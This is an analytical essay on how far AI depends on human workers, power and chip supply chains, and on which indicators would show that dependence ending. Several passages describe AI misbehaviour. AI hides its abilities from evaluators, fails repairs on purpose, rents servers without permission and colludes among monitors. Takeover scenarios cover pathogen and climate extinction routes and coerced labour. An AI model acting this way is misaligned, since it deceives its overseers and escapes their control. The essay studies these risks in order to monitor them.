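Governments and power companies could cut off AI's electricity, which would stop it faster than any strike. Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher, doubts that they would. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he argued that nobody will press the off button, and that this is a simpler problem than the familiar one of an AI that stops people from pressing it so that it can finish its task. Companies' share prices depend on AI, their systems are becoming part of the infrastructure, and hobbyists run open-source models on their own machines.

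A shutdown would immediately harm AI companies and their customers, while its benefit would be uncertain and shared by everyone. A country that shut down its AI alone would suffer its full share of the harm while AI continued elsewhere, so each government could favor a worldwide shutdown and still refuse to go first.

Human leverage weakens as people come to rely on AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns of a "gradual slide into dependence" in which people hand over nearly all intellectual work and eventually physical work too. If AI ran food deliveries and payments, cutting its power would also cut off people's supplies. AI would have the advantage, because a model whose files survive can resume after a month without electricity, but a city can't go a month without food.

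Human leverage could also fail because there is nobody to bargain with. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an economy of autonomous corporations that no person or institution is responsible for, where most people have lost the economic power to bid for humanity's survival. Workers who still did a few essential jobs could disrupt such an economy, but they might find nobody able to agree to their terms.

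Planning could make a shutdown more likely to work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends developing emergency protocols for AI that escapes human oversight. If officials had already decided who would disconnect what, they wouldn't have to negotiate it during the emergency. Participants in a RAND crisis exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also wanted a detailed response plan beforehand, along with more resilient infrastructure. But resilience measures such as backup power, which keeps hospitals running, can also make data centers harder to switch off.

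### Technology that could end the dependence suddenly

AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra considers tiny self-replicating machines possible and thinks they could plausibly come first. She thinks AI might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that replicate within hours. She is reluctant to put the probability of this route very low, but neither she nor Lee gives it a number. Lee gives self-sufficiency by any route less than a 10% chance within 20 years, so his probability for this route must also be below 10% over that period.

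Such machines would matter because of how fast they might spread. One gram of them, doubling every day, would become about a million tons in 40 days if energy and materials didn't run out. The gradual decline in human leverage that many commentators imagine wouldn't happen. But the machines would also have to run AI themselves or maintain the equipment that does, which bacteria can't do even though they copy themselves in hours.

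AI would need people to help develop them in a laboratory. But a laboratory has far fewer workers than the world's mines and power lines, and those workers might not know what the experiments were for. The scattering of work that Lee describes would therefore offer little protection against this route. His stronger reply is that the science could take decades.

RAND warns that millions of ordinary robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If people had already installed capable robots throughout the AI production stack, an AI that seized control of them could stop needing human workers in a day.

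### The best case for the barrier

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is the most careful support for the physical-barrier argument. Its pathogen scenario shows why an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to operate without human maintainers. In his Scientific American article, Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The AI would have to find the remaining communities while the people who maintained its power supply were dying. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

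If the disease killed workers at the same rate as everyone else, about 2,500 of the 25 million people working in electricity, chips and American data centers would survive, scattered across the world. RAND's team couldn't determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but didn't rule it out.

The requirement is less convincing for RAND's climate scenario. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, and that the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years. They would keep heating the planet after the AI had shut down. According to The Sociable's summary of the report, this scenario requires AI to organize large-scale chemical production, hide what it is doing, and aim for extinction. That shorter list doesn't include surviving without people, so an AI that didn't care about its own future might use human workers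 from start to finish.

Sabotage is a serious danger to an AI trying to survive. If it coerces 10,000 people, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of deliberately damaging something in a given year, it should expect about ten acts of sabotage a year. The chance of none is less than one in 20,000. Skilled workers would be especially dangerous because they could reassemble a fab tool slightly wrong and make the damage look like an ordinary fault. Open conflict could also break the grid, where one failure can shut down hundreds of power plants.

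Workers who follow simple instructions on camera have fewer chances to hide sabotage. An AI also wouldn't need a complete industry when it lost its human workers. If it had enough robots to keep the power on, its existing chips might last for years while it built the rest of the industry. But without those robots, it would have a strong reason to avoid mass killing and disorder.

AI could gain power while people keep making its chips for profit. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI no smarter than people could defeat humanity if it came to rival us in population and resources. The entrepreneur and author Gregory Stock doesn't believe the usual doomsday scenarios, but he argues in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* that people already serve AI willingly, so coercion might be unnecessary. The need for human workers is therefore a much stronger barrier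 to an AI that attacks them than to one that employs them.

### Shorter leverage, or none?

AI-directed labor, falling headcounts and new technology all shorten the period of human leverage. If AI-directed labor comes ten years before full robot replacement, most workers' leverage would end after about 30 years in the long case, rather than 40. In the short case of five years, workers might already be replaceable when AI first becomes dangerous.

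Collective action is a more fundamental problem, because if people would never refuse together, they have no leverage even today, when AI needs tens of millions of them. The Samsung dispute is evidence that people can act together, since workers in an essential industry organized and won. It is much weaker evidence that workers would give up their wages, or that a government would give up a large part of its economy, to stop an AI that still seemed useful. Leverage today probably belongs less to workers in general than to governments, power companies and a few suppliers that nobody can replace.

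## What signs would show that the dependence is ending?

The most direct sign would be a fall in the number of people AI needs. Discussing with Lee what to watch over the next few years, Cotra wanted her map of the AI production stack to show how many workers, machines and power plants sustain millions of copies of AI. She would then ask how many people could die today without affecting the AI, and track that number over time.

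AI could already do without billions of people, because most people neither work in AI production nor supply it. A more useful measure is the number of people AI still depends on, which rough counts put between about 25 million and hundreds of millions.

### What the map would have to record

Existing statistics could fill in part of the map. The US government publishes how many people in each occupation work in each industry, and Binder's input-output tables record what industries buy from each other. Suppose a product takes l hours of direct labor, plus a₁, a₂ and so on units of inputs that took L₁, L₂ and so on hours each to make. Its total labor is

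L = l + a₁L₁ + a₂L₂ + …

For example, if a server takes 20 hours to assemble and has eight chips that each took 15 hours to make, it represents 140 hours of work, not counting its other parts.

But total hours don't show which work is essential. Suppose AI production employs 900 people in a fab, 50 at a toolmaker, 30 at a power plant and 20 at a mine. If robots replace 850 of the fab's workers, the total workforce falls by 85%, to 150. A walkout at any of the four workplaces would still stop production if none of them can run without its remaining workers.

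Someone would therefore have to estimate how much output each workplace would lose if everyone left. Cotra uses this kind of test for AI research in Planned Obsolescence. She counts research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she calls arbitrary. Strikes give some evidence about physical workplaces, but short ones, such as the night shift that many Samsung workers skipped, end before many machines can break.

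### People per megawatt

Companies usually give a data center's size in megawatts, so staff per megawatt is a convenient measure. Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group, estimates that as few as 23,000 Americans held permanent data center jobs in 2024. It assumes the whole country had as many workers per megawatt as Virginia, about 1.5. Virginia had 5,050 MW, about a third of US capacity. The closest official employment category has about 20 times as many jobs, so anyone tracking staff per megawatt would have to use the same definition of a data center job every year.

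The largest new sites may employ fewer people per megawatt. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* reports that Meta's Hyperion site will have 1,000 permanent jobs, which would be about 0.6 per megawatt at the 1,632 MW that Epoch AI projects for early 2028.

Figures like these are promises, often from companies that want local approval. Information Age cites an estimate of one permanent job for every $33 million invested in a large AI data center. Latitude Media says Meta's $10 billion campus in Indiana will employ about 300 people, which fits that rate. Backers of a planned site in Queensland, Australia, promise 1,400 jobs, about twice what the rate would predict. Oracle (2026) expects to hire nearly 8,000 people at its data centers in four states. But Brookings, a research institute, notes that large projects often promise only dozens to a few hundred jobs.

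Staff per megawatt can also fall without any automation. The figure halves if new servers use twice as much power but need the same care, and a company could also lower it by replacing employees with contractors. A fall to 0.05 people per megawatt, or five people at a 100 MW site, would be harder to explain in these ways. Keeping one person on site around the clock takes about five employees, so a site with fewer must sometimes be empty.

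A growing AI industry also needs builders. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a policy institute's study of demand for skilled trades, assumes about 5 person-years of labor per megawatt of data center built and 6 per megawatt of power generation. At those rates, building 100 MW of each would take 1,100 person-years, about as much labor as running the data center for seven years with 1.5 workers per megawatt.

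### How reliable would robots have to be?

At Google, AI already does much of the diagnosis of hardware faults. In *HardwareDx*, Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) describe a system that the company has run for six months in more than 50 AI clusters. It uses test results, sensor readings and error logs to find which of a machine's 100-plus replaceable parts are faulty. More than 95% of the parts it flags are faulty, and it finds more than 95% of the faulty parts. It cut downtime on GPU machines by 18.3%.

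Counting every repair that involved AI would make Google look almost fully automated, even though technicians still make the repairs and experts take over the diagnosis if repeated attempts fail. A better measure is the share of repairs that robots physically carry out. Google's records already list each repair and whether the repaired machine passed its next test. If they also noted whether a person or a robot did the work, the company could easily calculate this share.

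Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, estimates how reliable robots would have to be in orbit, where sending a technician is extremely expensive. In his model, each megawatt needs about 400 service operations a year, about 70 for failed or worn-out parts and the rest for planned upgrades. He concludes that at most about one operation in 1,000 should need outside help, with a goal of about one in 10,000 for large sites. These figures come from a design exercise, not from experience, but they are a useful benchmark.

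The number of times a site needs help depends on its size:

| Size | Calls for help a year at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 100 MW | 40 | 4 |
| 1,000 MW | 400 | 40 |

At one in 1,000, a 1 MW site would have a 67% chance of running for a year without help (e^(−0.4)), while a 100 MW site would need help about every nine days. A record for unattended running therefore means little unless we know how big the site was. The standard could be lower on Earth, where a data center could skip upgrades and leave some broken machines unrepaired.

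Turyshev also estimates that each megawatt needs 560 to 700 hours of robot work a year. At 0.4 calls for help per megawatt each year, a robot would work 1,400 to 1,750 hours between calls. One robot working 20 hours a day could look after about 10 MW, so 10,000 robots could maintain about 100,000 MW of data centers. More humanoids than that were made in 2025, so human work in data centers could end without showing up in figures for global robot output.

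### Signs and warning values

The table lists the signs roughly from early to late. The last column refers to the six stages described earlier: data center upkeep (1), power (2), construction (3), robots (4), older chips (5) and leading chips (6).

| What to measure | Latest figure or closest evidence | Warning value | Who could measure it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff per MW of data center | About 1.5 in the US in 2024; about 0.6 planned at Hyperion | 0.05 at a 100 MW site, including contractors | Operators, labor agencies | 1 |
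| Humanoids made per year | 16,000 in 2025, doubling every 6 months | 1 million, mostly for buyers who reorder them for paid work | Robot makers, independent analysts | 4 |
| Share of physical repairs that machines finish alone | Technicians make the repairs that Google's AI prescribes; Meta's test robots work under supervision | 90% across a whole site | Operators, from repair records | 1 |
| Hours of robot work between failures that need a person | 24 hours of folding napkins without help | 1,500 hours of varied repairs | Companies that use the robots | 1–4 |
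| Days a data center runs with nobody entering | Two years for 864 servers on the seabed | 90 days at 100 MW, with no fewer working chips at the end | Auditors, from door logs | 1 |
| Labor to build 1 MW | About 5 person-years for a data center, 6 for power generation | Under 0.5 for either | Builders, labor agencies | 3 |
| A power plant that runs for a year without people | Remote operation is common, but people make repairs | One plant, including its fuel supply | Owners, regulators | 2 |
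| Staff hours per wafer | Production staff down about 85% on some Samsung packaging lines | Down 90% across a wafer fab | Chipmakers | 5–6 |
| Staff hours per tool repair | A person controls Lam's Dextro robot | Down 90%, including repairs of unexpected faults | Chipmakers, toolmakers | 5–6 |
| A fab that runs for a year without people | Company targets for about 2030 | One fab, even for older chips | Chipmakers, their customers | 5–6 |
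| People AI production couldn't lose | Probably tens of millions or more | Under 1 million, or a fall by half in one year | Whoever builds Cotra's map | All |

The warning values are judgments, set at levels that ordinary efficiency gains would be unlikely to explain. For example, 90 days at 100 MW roughly matches Turyshev's goal of one call for help per 10,000 operations. The condition about working chips matters because, at a 9% annual failure rate, a data center with no repairs would lose only about 2% of its chips in 90 days.

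Early signs leave more time to respond, but they are weaker evidence. Staff per megawatt could fall a long way while AI still needed millions of miners, line workers and toolmakers. A fab that ran for a year without people would be much stronger evidence, but in the short case it might appear only in the last two years before AI became self-sufficient.

Slow statistics would use up much of the warning time. If annual figures come out a year late and people want three of them before they believe in a trend, they would confirm it four years after it began. Quarterly figures published a quarter late would let them confirm it in one year.

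### Why Cotra and Lee would read the same data differently

Cotra would count any automation of the stack as progress, whether by humanoids or specialized machines. If machines weren't taking over more of it, she would conclude that things were going more slowly than she expected.

Lee thinks humanoid robots are the key sign, because he expects specialized robots to leave the last few percent of most jobs to people. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people still had an essential role. But if companies could put humanoids into a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so.

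Suppose specialized machines cut a factory's staff from 100 to five. Cotra would see most of the dependence disappearing, while Lee would see his prediction confirmed and expect the last five people to stay. Cotra accepted that Lee might be right that replacing the last workers would take humanoids or something more exotic. If companies then built 40 such factories, the total staff would rise from 100 to 200, even though each factory needed 95% fewer people. Cotra's map would have to record both the staff per factory and the total, because the total matters most for whether a small group could keep AI running.

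Cotra's forecast is hard to test early by counting the people AI still needs. For that number to fall from 25 million to 1,000 in ten years, it would have to halve about every eight months on average. But if she is right about general-purpose robots, it might fall slowly for years and then collapse. She would look for earlier evidence in the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids made. If the hands were still bad, she would want to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million, or whether nobody knew how. She also expects AI for general-purpose robots to improve meaningfully within a couple of years, and would lengthen her timeline if there were no progress at all.

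Lee's test has a different weakness. He said that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids would be a sign he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. That sign may already have appeared, since Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid output doubles every six months, but Lee could reasonably discount robots sold for research or marketing. He would also watch the robots' price and how easy they are to repair. Prices can fall quickly, as they have for four-legged robots, which now start at about $1,600, but a cheap robot may still break every week.

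Counting humanoid robots could also fail to reveal the change. If companies redesigned equipment for simpler robots, as Microsoft did with its glass storage library, AI might stop needing people while humanoids remained rare. Neither Cotra's map nor Lee's test would give much warning of tiny self-replicating machines developed in a laboratory.

### False alarms

A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task once, not how often it fails. Microsoft has shown a robot replacing every connector on a switch, but a company can make an unreliable robot look good by filming until it gets a clean run. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row in about 35% of attempts. Outsiders should therefore ask how many attempts the company made and whether people had prepared the equipment.

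If a technician in another city guides a robot's arm, the building may be empty, but the work still depends on a person. One operator who steps in occasionally for 50 robots is a much bigger change than one operator per robot, so reports should include the hours that remote staff work.

Company targets are even weaker evidence. Hyperscale Data described the humanoids for its Michigan data center as its subsidiary's own production, but ServerNews reports that the company is buying them from the Chinese maker Agibot and that the subsidiary may resell them under its own brand. Adding Hyperscale Data's output to Agibot's could count the same robots twice.

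### Missed alarms

Counting workers would not show whether robots could replace them. If power plants kept their repair crews because the crews were cheap or a union contract protected them, AI would look far from independent, even though companies might need only a year or two to install capable robots. Results from robot trials would give an earlier warning.

During the ambiguous period that Cotra expects, the only sure way to learn whether the few remaining people could be replaced would be to run an expensive trial without them. She thinks AI research would probably halt within weeks if today's AI agents had to do it alone, though tens of thousands of them might instead make a little progress over several years. A fab without people might similarly produce nothing usable for months and then slowly begin to make working chips, in which case a company that ended the trial after a month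 would wrongly conclude that the fab needed its staff.

AI might also hide what it can do. In Mohseni's model, people would stop a highly capable AI if they recognized it, and such systems aren't too common. A capable AI then hides its ability if the cost of doing so is less than

(1 − η)V,

where V is how much the AI values being allowed to continue and η is the chance that evaluators detect the concealment. If hiding costs a tenth of V, evaluators need at least a 90% chance of detecting it to deter the AI. A friendly AI could have the same incentive, so hiding isn't proof of hostility.

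An AI that controlled repair robots could fail at some repairs on purpose to make people believe it still needed their help. Records of the robots' physical work are a partial defense, because completed repairs are harder to hide than the ability to make them. The records therefore give at least a minimum for how independent the AI is.

Cotra suggests that people could also watch for an AI taking steps to become more self-sufficient, as it would if it were trying to take over. These steps might include renting servers without permission, or paying people to install equipment at a site its developers didn't know about.

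### Reporting the signs and keeping people in key roles

Some of the raw data is already public. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the IEA count workers, Denain and Rivière have estimated robot output, and Metaculus collects forecasts of what robots will be able to do. Data center operators and chipmakers could keep more revealing records, such as who entered a building, who made each repair and how often a robot needed help. To compare companies, outsiders would need these records in a common format that also covered contractors and remote operators. Companies might resist, since the figures could expose reliability problems to competitors and planned job cuts to staff.

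Mohseni proposes tracking how much of the labor, chips and power AI needs still depends on people, in addition to monitoring AI's capability. He also warns against choosing monitors from among the AI systems being monitored. If honest monitors catch 80% of hostile systems, but a quarter of the monitors are hostile and report nothing, the detection rate falls to 60%.

Governments could also deliberately keep people in key roles. Nuclear regulators generally already require operators on site, though for safety rather than leverage. Such a rule preserves jobs, but it preserves dependence only if machines can't do the work. If robots could do an operator's job, an AI that no longer obeyed the law would lose nothing when the operator walked out. To preserve dependence, people would have to leave some essential task unautomated.

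Mohseni finds that if AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, competition leaves each group with only what it would get if bargaining failed, however much AI depends on that input. A country that kept human technicians in its fabs would therefore gain little leverage if AI could get the same chips from automated fabs abroad.

A single supplier that nobody could replace would have more power, but it might not use that power for everyone's benefit. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group controls what AI depends on, and the group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent. Everyone else has to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier.
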